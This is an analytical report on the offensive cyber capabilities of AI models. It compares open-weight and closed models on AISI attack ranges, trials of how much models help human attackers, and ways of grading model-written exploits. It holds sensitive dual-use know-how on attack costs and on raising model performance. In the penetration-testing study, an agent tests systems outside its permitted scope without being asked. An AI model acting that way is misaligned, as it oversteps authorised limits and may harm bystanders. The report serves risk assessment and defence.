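AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. OpenAI's newest models had already solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a set-up mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which makes its success a little less impressive.

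Open-weight models had therefore caught up with the closed models of June but not with those of the autumn. The difference on Zero Energy was also qualitative, because the two Astra models found routes through the network that AISI had not put there, while Kimi K3.1 Pro could follow a difficult route only if there was one to find.

Epoch AI compares models using its Cyber ECI, an index that places them on one scale based on their cybersecurity benchmark scores, and uses no ranges of its own. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry identifies GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on this scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported its score as 160 in *The Epoch Brief* that October. GPT-5.4 from March scored 157, GPT-5.5 from April scored 162, and the two leading closed models scored 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so small differences on the index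 may not be real.

### What a lag in months measures

The estimates look more alike than they are, because the evaluators used different tests and counted the months in different ways.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | Narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | Narrow tasks | 5 months |
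| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Index of benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | Three new ranges | About 4.5 months |

Epoch estimates a longer lag between open-weight and closed models than AISI does, but the two estimates are compatible because they measure the lag differently. AISI finds the closed model whose results are most similar to the open-weight model's and counts the months between their release dates. Epoch counts back from the present, so its figure also includes any time since the open-weight model came out and grows every month until a better open-weight model appears.

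The 4.5-month lag is measured to October, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot did not publish the weights until November. November is the better date for assessing the risks specific to open weights, because Moonshot controlled access to the model until then. Counting to November makes the lag longer than five months.

The lag between closed and open-weight models also depends on which achievement the evaluator chooses. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026, and Kimi K3 completed it after its release in July, a gap of about three months. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that AISI had recorded six successes in ten attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. The three-month lag may be the most relevant one for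 an attacker who needs only one success, but an attacker who needs a dependable tool would have to wait longer.

Even if the lag between models stays the same in months, the gap in what they can do can grow. AISI has also measured how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. A model six months ahead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long if the doubling time is 8 months, and about 2.4 times as long if it is 4.7 months.

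The lag also cannot be used as a forecast. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on the new ranges suggest that open-weight models have now made similar jumps. The NCSC now considers it likely that they will match today's best closed models during 2027. AISI values the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare, though attackers also take time to switch models.

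### What the attacks cost to run

Open-weight models were much cheaper to run than closed ones in AISI's July tests. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

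These savings make little difference to a single attack, because even $85 is very little compared with the cost of 20 hours of an expert's time. They matter more to someone who wants to attack many targets or retry often. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs help little if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step.

Failed attempts also cost money. Each successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, three successes in ten would mean about $140 per success on Doing Life, and one in ten about $420 on the advanced version. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 and GPT-6 Astra's was $429, while Kimi K3.1 Pro did not succeed at any price AISI tried. Attacking a difficult target can therefore cost less with a more expensive model.

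All these figures are based on hosted-service prices. An attacker who wants to avoid any oversight would have to run the model privately, and the cost would depend on the hardware and how heavily they used it. AISI ran the open-weight models in its July tests through other providers, so it cautions that real costs may differ.

### Whether the tests underestimate open-weight models

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out its best performance. This includes choosing the model's instructions, tools and harness (the software that manages its work). AISI says its July tests probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune the set-up for them.

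Open-weight models may help attackers more than slightly. Security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* compared open-weight models with Claude Opus at finding software flaws. The open-weight models trailed on harder programs, but a good harness (the software around the model) closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1, which differs from GLM-5 only in its later training, matched Opus throughout. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a similar result at the US contractor Booz Allen, where changing the software around the models removed the differences between them.

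Better elicitation helps closed models too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that in late 2024 the best outside software raised the success rate of leading models on programming tasks by almost 40 per cent. The gap between open-weight and closed models narrows only if open-weight models gain more from better elicitation. Iozzo's results suggest that this sometimes happens, but they come from one researcher's comparison on one kind of work. People who hold the weights can also keep improving the harness, and the model itself, for years after the evaluation. Except in a few tests on deliberately modified models, evaluators measure only the version that the developer published.

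Token limits can also make tests understate what models can do. AISI noted in May that models were still making progress on its ranges when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have produced more complete runs. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that, with the original limit, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When researchers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, this rose to 10.5 hours. Some of the increase may come from the second try, since rerunning only the failures can't lower a score.

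Token limits may favour closed models, though this is less clear. An equal limit disadvantages a model that uses many tokens on each step, and money is more likely than tokens to limit an attacker. For $85, GLM-5.2 could use almost twice as many tokens as Opus 4.6. AISI raised its limit to 200 million tokens when it compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

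### Safeguards during testing

AISI and CAISI tested the leading closed models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Critics can fairly object that the public cannot use those versions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports, for example, that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests when OpenAI tested whether people could trick it into giving forbidden cyber help. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, however, and it refused none of the tasks.

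Testing closed models with their safeguards off is a good way to measure how far open-weight developers are behind in building capable models. It is unsuitable for judging what an ordinary attacker gains from an open-weight release, because that attacker's alternative is a closed model with its safeguards on, which may be less useful to them than an open-weight model with lower scores. An open-weight model that is several months behind may therefore still be the most capable one that some attackers can freely use.

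CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models but left every model's trained refusals in place, and those refusals may also have affected its results. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten exploit-development tasks. Its refusals therefore probably had little effect on its ExploitBench score.

### Small samples and planted routes

Ten or twelve runs are too few to separate models of similar ability. Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and two in ten with about 3 to 56 per cent. The Doing Life results therefore can't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better than Mythos 5, or rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because chance is very unlikely to explain 11 successes in 11 runs for one model and none in 12 for another.

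The choice of tests can also change which model looks better. In an earlier CAISI comparison, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5 on one set of security tasks, slightly above the closed Claude Opus 4's 46.9. On a second set, gpt-oss scored 42.2 and Opus 4 scored 66.7. Kimi K3.1 Pro's match with Mythos 5 covers three ranges and does not include exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been weakest.

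Tests also become less informative over time. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but only 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. When the best models reach the maximum score, the benchmark can no longer show how far ahead they are. An open-weight model could then appear to catch up just because the closed models cannot score any higher.

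The most serious objection is that the builders of a range deliberately plant a route for the attacker. The Last Ones and both Doing Life ranges have one, so a model that searches well enough will eventually find it. Real networks often have weaknesses too, but not always. Booz Allen found that planted flaws exaggerate what models can do. Nearly every model it tested did well on a planted flaw, but all nine scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of software.

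Leading closed models have since made progress on this kind of work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the highest level. The most direct evidence on open-weight models is Kimi K3.1 Pro's 12 failures on Zero Energy, which suggest that it cannot yet break into a well-secured network without a known weakness.

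None of AISI's ranges had human or automated defenders working against the model, and triggering an alert carried no penalty. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts can keep trying in a simulation, but in a real network its failed attempts could alert defenders before it succeeds.

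## Exploitability: what trials with human participants found

To measure uplift, researchers give people hacking tasks and let some of them use a model. Published results have changed quickly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that 2025 chatbots made little measurable difference to most participants. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported that experienced security testers with an open-weight model broke into an internal network more than four times as often as testers without one.

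### How a trial isolates uplift

To know exactly how much a model helped one person, a researcher would have to watch that person do the same task with and without it. But the person would already know the answer on the second attempt. Researchers therefore run randomised controlled trials, in which they randomly assign participants to a group that may use the model or a control group that may not. Random assignment tends to spread skill and motivation evenly, so if the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

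Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest on Hack The Box, an online platform for hacking practice. The 120 teams that used AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than the 958 human-only teams. This comparison is much weaker than one with random assignment because teams chose which category to enter, and those that had already set up an AI agent may have been more skilled or more serious about winning.

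Researchers estimate uplift by subtracting the success rate without the model from the success rate with it. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 13 of 20 participants with the model (65 per cent) found a security weakness on an internal machine, compared with 3 of 20 without it (15 per cent), so the estimated uplift is 50 percentage points. Expressed as a ratio, success was 4.3 times as likely with the model. A rise from 1 to 4.3 per cent would give the same ratio, so readers need to see both rates.

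With only 40 people, luck could account for part of the difference. Treating the two groups as independent samples gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 20 to 70 percentage points. The model almost certainly helped in this setting, but how much is uncertain.

The result also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Some of these studies gave the control group only internet search or other non-AI tools, while others provided human experts or alternative software. Control participants may also secretly use AI, since they can open a chatbot far more easily than patients in a drug trial can get the drug. Participants know whether they have AI, so some of the measured uplift may come from their expectations.

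### RAND's trial of low-skilled attackers

AISI commissioned RAND to study how AI affects attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half could use AI chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are all closed-weight.

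The challenges made up three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Most of the trial's estimates for completing a chain were not statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence that novices gained more as limited. However, the pattern matches other studies in which AI helped the least skilled people most.

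The chatbots helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding": the chatbots seem to have given beginners some basic skills, or the motivation to continue. If that is right, chatbots may mainly increase the number of people who attempt an attack. RAND therefore advises developers to avoid enabling new attackers, and companies to patch known flaws and expect attackers to be more persistent.

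AI may also have saved time. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed. If AI helps weaker participants finish, more of the finishers in the AI group will be slow, and the comparison will understate the time saved.

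### Why "not significant" does not mean "no uplift"

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when the model had no effect. A result that misses this standard is consistent with zero uplift, but it may also be consistent with a large uplift.

In a hypothetical trial, 8 of 40 novices finish a challenge without AI and 15 of 40 finish it with AI. The estimated uplift is 17.5 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 37 points. The result is consistent with anything from no effect to a near tripling of the success rate. Reporting only "no significant uplift" would hide the possibility of a large effect.

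A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If the true success rates were 20 and 37.5 per cent, a trial with 40 people in each group would find a significant difference only about 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent, a common target, would take about 100 people in each group. Researchers can calculate how many participants they need before they recruit anyone. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of whether language models help developers to fix software flaws, settled on 60 participants because that was enough to detect a medium-sized effect in its design. The median sample in the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110, which is small for a trial that also compares novices with more skilled people.

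Very hard tasks also reduce statistical power. If a chatbot had doubled the chance of completing one of RAND's harder chains from 1 to 2 per cent, the effect would have been almost undetectable among 157 people. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring partial progress. *Script Kiddie Uplift* did so with 38 novices, who got nearly one step further on average with code from a model.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 405B. Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with other technical backgrounds. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 as a chatbot. With the model, the non-experts completed 22 per cent more phases of the attack and the experts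 completed 6 per cent fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study had low statistical power, so it could detect only large effects.

Meta's study was also not a randomised trial, because everyone worked without the model first. Practice in the first hour could have made the model look more useful than it was. Time pressure could have made it look less useful if the second hour ran into participants' meetings.

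A non-significant result can still be informative if the trial is large enough. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to reconstruct a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. An approximate confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 7. A large rise is therefore unlikely, but because the success rate was so low, the trial cannot rule out that AI doubled it.

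Even an informative trial result goes out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations from the biology trial and found that the chatbots had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial's result therefore depended partly on the models available in mid-2025, and the same is probably true of RAND's cyber trial.

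### The same challenges with agents

RAND soon gave the same challenges to AI agents, as reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in all. Their instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the earlier trial, people worked with a chatbot for up to eight hours and almost never completed the harder challenges.

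The follow-up tested models available in April 2026, while the trial had used models available in August 2025. It also used agents instead of chatbots. A person using a chatbot must understand, carry out and correct its advice, so a novice who mistypes a command or misreads an error message can fail even when the advice is good. An agent runs the commands and reads the errors itself. Because the follow-up changed both things at once, its results don't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from agents doing most of the work for the novice.

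The follow-up measured the agents' capability and was not a trial of people, since it had no novices and no control group. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now get the same results. The inference is plausible because the instructions were so simple. But researchers who had designed the challenges knew that each had a solution and could recognise when the agent was stuck. A novice might stop too early, or believe an agent that wrongly reported success.

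The reported speed also calls for some caution because not every run started from a clean system. In at least one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. RAND treats this as a finding about attacks, because a criminal's agent could likewise exploit a system that someone else had broken into and the owner had only partly repaired.

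The trial's result is still not a reliable guide to current risk, because the agents finished chains that nearly all the participants had failed to finish, and did so for the price of a meal. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. Their evidence is weaker for real systems than for the challenges, which had no defenders to notice an attack and respond. They call for future tests to include defenders.

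### Experienced testers with an open-weight model

Yu and colleagues studied penetration testing, in which security professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission and report what they find. They matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by experience, then gave one randomly chosen member of each pair access to a model. Thirteen of the 20 people in each group had sustained or extensive experience, and only one was near the beginner's end of the scale.

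Participants had eight hours to test a simulated network with four zones. Only one could be reached from outside, and participants had to break through it to get to the office, operations and core zones. They received an entry address and a list of what they were allowed to test, but no information about the machines or their flaws. The assisted group used Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, instead of an Anthropic model. Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek's model partly because it could do authorised security work without frequent safety interruptions.

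Security experts checked every reported weakness against the evidence. They accepted 128 distinct findings across all participants and one run by an agent working alone. They scored each from 1 point, for information with no demonstrated harm, to 8 points, for complete control of a machine or its main function.

| Measure | With the model (20 people) | Without it (20 people) | Agent alone (1 run) |
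|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Mean number of machines or services with a finding | 5.70 | 2.55 | – |
| Reached the internal network | 13 people | 3 people | No |
| Tested something out of scope | 15 people | 2 people | Yes |
| Out-of-scope actions in total | 505 | 8 | 73 |

The assisted person had both a higher score and more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be luck. High and critical findings accounted for most of the assisted participants' lead in mean score (30.55 of 39.20 points). Using the model cost roughly $7.50 per person, about 5 per cent of the $150 that each participant received.

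The gain also remained after experts checked the findings. Assisted participants submitted some weak claims, including reports that exaggerated an attack or named the wrong machine. The experts rejected 25.5 per cent of the assisted group's 411 candidate findings, compared with about 19 per cent of the other group's 139, so the model's errors cancelled only a small part of its benefit.

Human skill still mattered. A participant working without the model earned the highest individual score, 158, while the best assisted participant scored 135. The unassisted group also made 16 findings that the assisted group missed, including ten rated high and one rated critical.

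### What the people added

The agent working alone scored higher than the average person in either group, but it never gained a foothold on an internal machine. It concentrated on one web application, which yielded many findings but no way further in. Several assisted participants redirected their model when it stalled. One participant's model reported that it had run out of options, but the participant told it to search more widely, and it then broke into the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

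Participants intervened 1,131 times, with a median of 44 interventions per person, and those who intervened more tended to score higher. One participant intervened 14 times and scored 12, while another, whose model processed about the same amount of text (roughly 500 million tokens), intervened 83 times and scored 135. This does not prove that intervening raises the score, because a tester who is making progress also has more to direct. Together with the individual cases, though, the pattern suggests that people contributed by choosing targets and persisting, while the model did most of the technical work.

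A single failed run is weak evidence that agents need people, because an agent that succeeds half the time has an even chance of failing any one run. The failure shows a limit of one open-weight model in one set-up, and a different model or harness might not have that limit. Stronger models have got much further without human help. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two closed models beat AISI's most difficult cyber range.

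Similar tools may also lead people to attack in similar ways. Twelve of the 13 assisted participants who reached the internal network entered through the same application. Two of the three unassisted participants who got in used a network gateway instead, and no assisted participant succeeded by that route. A defender who knows which routes attackers tend to take when using a popular model could perhaps close those first, but one network is too little evidence to rely on.

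The out-of-scope testing is mainly a problem for legitimate testers, who may break the law if they touch systems without the owner's authorisation. Four people took 87 per cent of the 505 actions, but the difference between the groups remains when they are excluded. In one case the model discovered a network outside the permitted area and tested it without being asked. Criminals have no permitted area, but an agent working for them may likewise attack machines nobody chose, including those of bystanders.

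### How well volunteers stand in for attackers

Researchers cannot recruit the criminals whose behaviour they want to predict. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers rely on students, professionals and other stand-ins, whose motives and constraints differ. A volunteer may give up after a few dull hours, when a criminal expecting a large payment would continue. Volunteers also don't risk punishment, which may make them bolder than real attackers.

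Researchers also choose the target that trial participants attack. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, describes a real case in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used stolen passwords and several commercial AI services to break into a number of devices, which had weak passwords and no second login check. RAND's novices had to solve the challenge they were given, but this attacker could try many devices and take the easiest. Low success rates on a hard, fixed target therefore don't show that unskilled attackers are harmless.

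Participants' skill with AI matters separately from their skill in security. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner with AI may show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, raises the same point about the biology trial, in which 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image to their chatbot, although doing so might have helped them find mistakes. Researchers can train participants beforehand or divide them by experience, and they need to report which they did, because a trial of untrained users is weak evidence about attackers who use these tools every day.

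### What carries over to open-weight models

The four cyber studies differ in several ways at once, so their results cannot simply be ranked.

| Study | People | Model | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 62 Meta employees | Llama 3 405B (open-weight) | Chatbot |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical participants | Several closed-weight models | Chatbot |
| Sperisen and colleagues | None | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (closed-weight) | Agent |
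| Yu and colleagues | 40 penetration testers | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | Agent |

The weak results came from chatbots and the strong ones from agents, and each group includes an open-weight and a closed-weight model. Whether people use a model as a chatbot or as an agent may therefore matter more than whether its weights are public. But the agents were also newer, and the study that combined agents with people used experienced testers. None of these four published trials shows what a novice achieves with an open-weight agent.

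Refusals make it harder to apply RAND's trial to open-weight models. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of those had to follow up three or more times. An equally capable open-weight model that refused less would probably have saved them time. But the open-weight models of 2025 were well behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, so a novice who switched to one would have faced fewer refusals and received worse help. The trial cannot show which would have mattered more.

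That trade-off had changed by mid-2026. In AISI's tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's follow-up, on narrow security tasks, but worse in a long attack. Open-weight agents can therefore probably solve at least some of RAND's challenges, though RAND has not reported testing any such agents. The small effects in RAND's 2025 trial are not good evidence that an open-weight model released now would also have small effects.

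Open weights stay the same once downloaded, so researchers can give every participant in a trial an identical model and repeat the trial years later. With a hosted model, participants in a long study may use different versions without anyone noticing. A researcher running a cyber study told Paskov and colleagues that a hosted model had started to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

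Timing is a harder problem, because the biology trial ran for eight weeks and four new frontier models came out in that time. METR proposes running detailed trials about every six months and using quicker tests for the releases in between. If a later trial found more uplift than expected, the developer could tighten the model's safeguards. METR says this works only for releases that a developer can meaningfully reverse, which excludes open weights. The developer of an open-weight model would need the trial result before publishing the weights, and would also have to allow for people getting better at using the model afterwards.

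None of the four studies made the comparison needed to estimate marginal risk. Yu and colleagues compared an open-weight model with no language model, but 95 per cent of the 167 penetration testers in their separate survey had used a language model for this work in the past year. Attackers without DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would probably use another model too. To estimate what its release added, a trial would need a group using an older open-weight model or a closed model with its safeguards on. METR notes that adding a model to a trial is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. However, each extra group needs enough people to detect a difference, and the difference between two models is likely to be smaller than the difference between a model and none.

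## Whether a model's output would work as it stands

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so many assessments look only at a model's output. An evaluator asks the model for something an attacker might want, such as an exploit for a known flaw, and then judges whether the result would work. This is hard to judge because an answer can succeed in some respects but not others.

### From a willing answer to a working attack

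Suppose an evaluator asks a model for a program that uses a known flaw in a web server to read a private file. The model might comply but describe the wrong flaw. It might describe the right flaw but write a program that stops with an error. The program might finish and print a success message without reading the file. Or it might read the file on the evaluator's test server but fail on a company's server that runs a slightly different version of the software.

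| Level | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The model attempts the task instead of refusing | The answer itself |
| Technical correctness | The facts and the approach are right | An expert reader or a reliable reference answer |
| Running code | The program starts and finishes without errors | A run in a suitable environment |
| Intended effect in a test | The program achieves its goal by using the flaw | A check that the program cannot fake |
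| Effect on a real target | The attack survives the target's own versions, settings and defences | Tests on varied, defended systems, or records of real attacks |

An answer can fail at one level and still be useful. If a program stops because one component is missing, an expert might repair it in minutes, but a beginner might give up. Irregular's framework rates how much of an attack an answer completes, which is separate from whether the answer works, because a flawless answer may cover only one small step.

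### Willing but often wrong

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, measured compliance and correctness separately. They put 100 requests to three leading chatbots of the time. Each request was for help with a small task that might come up partway through an attack, and was worded neutrally enough to have come from a system administrator. They marked the answers automatically, by searching for expected phrases or by running the requested scripts in isolated containers. They acknowledge that searching for phrases can lead to a valid answer being marked wrong.

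The chatbots complied with 90 to 99 per cent of the requests but answered only 33 to 55 per cent correctly. GPT-4 refused almost nothing and was right about half of the time. Models have improved so much since then that these scores are only of historical interest, but they show that compliance rates can be misleading. Judged by compliance alone, the chatbots would have looked roughly two to three times as useful as they were.

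Lukošiūtė and Swanda mainly argue that even a correct answer doesn't establish much risk. Attackers also have to adopt the tool, which they are more likely to do if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in new attackers.

Their example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models could already write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. An industry group recorded a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. So the difficulty of writing emails probably wasn't what had held attackers back, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda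 accept that slow adoption of the models could also explain the figures.

They concluded that chatbots used as assistants posed only a moderate risk, because the chatbots sped up familiar techniques without allowing attacks on a much larger scale. They also considered the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, and that broad capability testing is therefore useful as an early warning. They replied that researchers still have to set priorities.

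Lukošiūtė and Swanda presented their conclusion as provisional. They wrote that they might become more concerned about novices if an open-weight model without safety training became much more accurate on their questions. They also expected risk to rise considerably if ready-made tools for automating parts of an attack became freely available. Open-weight agents have since come somewhat closer to meeting both conditions, so the argument about adoption remains more convincing than the conclusion.

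### What a reader can tell without running the code

An experienced reader can spot an exploit that targets the wrong version, skips a step or assumes an unrealistically weak password. Reading the code is also safe and doesn't require a copy of the target. But a reader has to predict how the code will behave, and can miss problems that depend on timing or on the machine.

*AEAS* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to automate this kind of reading for exploits already on the web. A language model examines the code and its documentation and judges whether the attack works remotely, what conditions it needs, what it achieves and how complete the code is. The system combines these judgements with a measure of popularity to produce a score. It never runs the exploit, because setting up the right environment for each one would take a lot of time and resources.

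An evaluator checked the system by trying 611 public exploits for 64 flaws on virtual machines. Of these, 314 (51.4 per cent) worked as intended. Another 115 (18.8 per cent) showed that the flaw was present but could not carry out the attack, and the remaining 182 failed.

This is a useful baseline for judging a model. If half of a model's exploits fail, they may be no worse than what an attacker would find by searching the web, although a fair comparison would have to use the same flaws. The working exploits needed an average of 1.1 corrections and took 8.5 minutes to assess and run. A test that requires code to work exactly as written would therefore reject many exploits that an attacker could get working within minutes.

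AEAS was fairly good at choosing among exploits. For the 47 flaws with at least one working exploit, its top choice worked 80.9 per cent of the time, and its top three always included one that worked. Its mistakes show the limits of judging exploits by reading them. It accepted one exploit that was thoroughly documented but failed when the evaluator ran it, and another that was a honeypot, or decoy.

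Six security professionals also reviewed the system's severity scores for 150 flaws and agreed with 91.3 per cent of them, compared with 53.3 per cent of CVSS scores. Each professional reviewed 25 flaws, so each flaw apparently received only one opinion, and the figure doesn't show how often experts would agree with one another. They judged whether a score fitted their experience, not whether a particular exploit would run. The language models that Shen and colleagues tried matched human labels only 63 to 83 per cent of the time on narrower questions about what an exploit requires.

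AEAS gives a flaw a low score if no public exploit exists, on the grounds that attackers would lack the tools to use it. That assumption becomes unreliable once a model can write the exploit.

### A second model as the marker

Expert time is scarce, so researchers often have another language model grade the exploits. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write exploits for publicly known flaws. GPT-5.2 compared each answer with a reference exploit and gave it up to 26 points on eight criteria.

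| Criterion | What it rewards | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting accuracy | Aiming at the right flaw in the right version | 5 |
| Reproducibility and determinism | Behaving the same way every time | 5 |
| Environment safety and side effects | Avoiding damage | 4 |
| Provability and verification | Reporting clearly whether the exploit worked | 4 |
| Logic flow clarity | A clear and suitable strategy | 3 |
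| Collateral detection and handling | Guarding against unintended use | 2 |
| Implementation quality | Sturdy code | 2 |
| Code documentation | Readable code | 1 |

A rubric like this can give credit for unfinished work and show where an answer is weak, unlike a pass-or-fail grade. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on flaws that let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, with 16.96 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, scored 14.54, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6.

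However, the total is a poor measure of whether an exploit would work. Seven of the 26 points reward avoiding damage, guarding against unintended use, and documentation, which are useful in research code but which a criminal doesn't need. A model can also score low because it refuses requests rather than because it lacks skill. GPT-5 scored 4.10, and more than half of that came from provability, the only criterion on which an answer without a real exploit can earn points. In early tests, GPT-5 refused more than 82 per cent of requests for exploits, so its low score probably reflects refusals more than lack of skill.

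Most importantly, Chen and colleagues did not run the exploits. They used a model to score how closely each one resembled good work, and their main results include no comparison with human marking. They recommend testing correctness mainly by running the exploits, and using a model to score qualities such as completeness and realism. They first tried o3 as the marker, but found that its marking became inconsistent as the instructions grew longer.

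Model markers can agree closely with people on narrower questions. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judged whether a reported flaw matched a known one. Two doctoral students in security agreed with each other on all 50 sampled cases, and the model agreed with them on 48. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be from about 86 to over 99 per cent. Matching a report to a known answer is also much easier than predicting whether unfamiliar code will work, so this rate can't be applied to exploit rubrics.

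### Running the code in isolation

Evaluators can run an exploit on an isolated test machine and observe what happens instead of predicting it. But they still have to decide what counts as success, and the obvious signs are unreliable.

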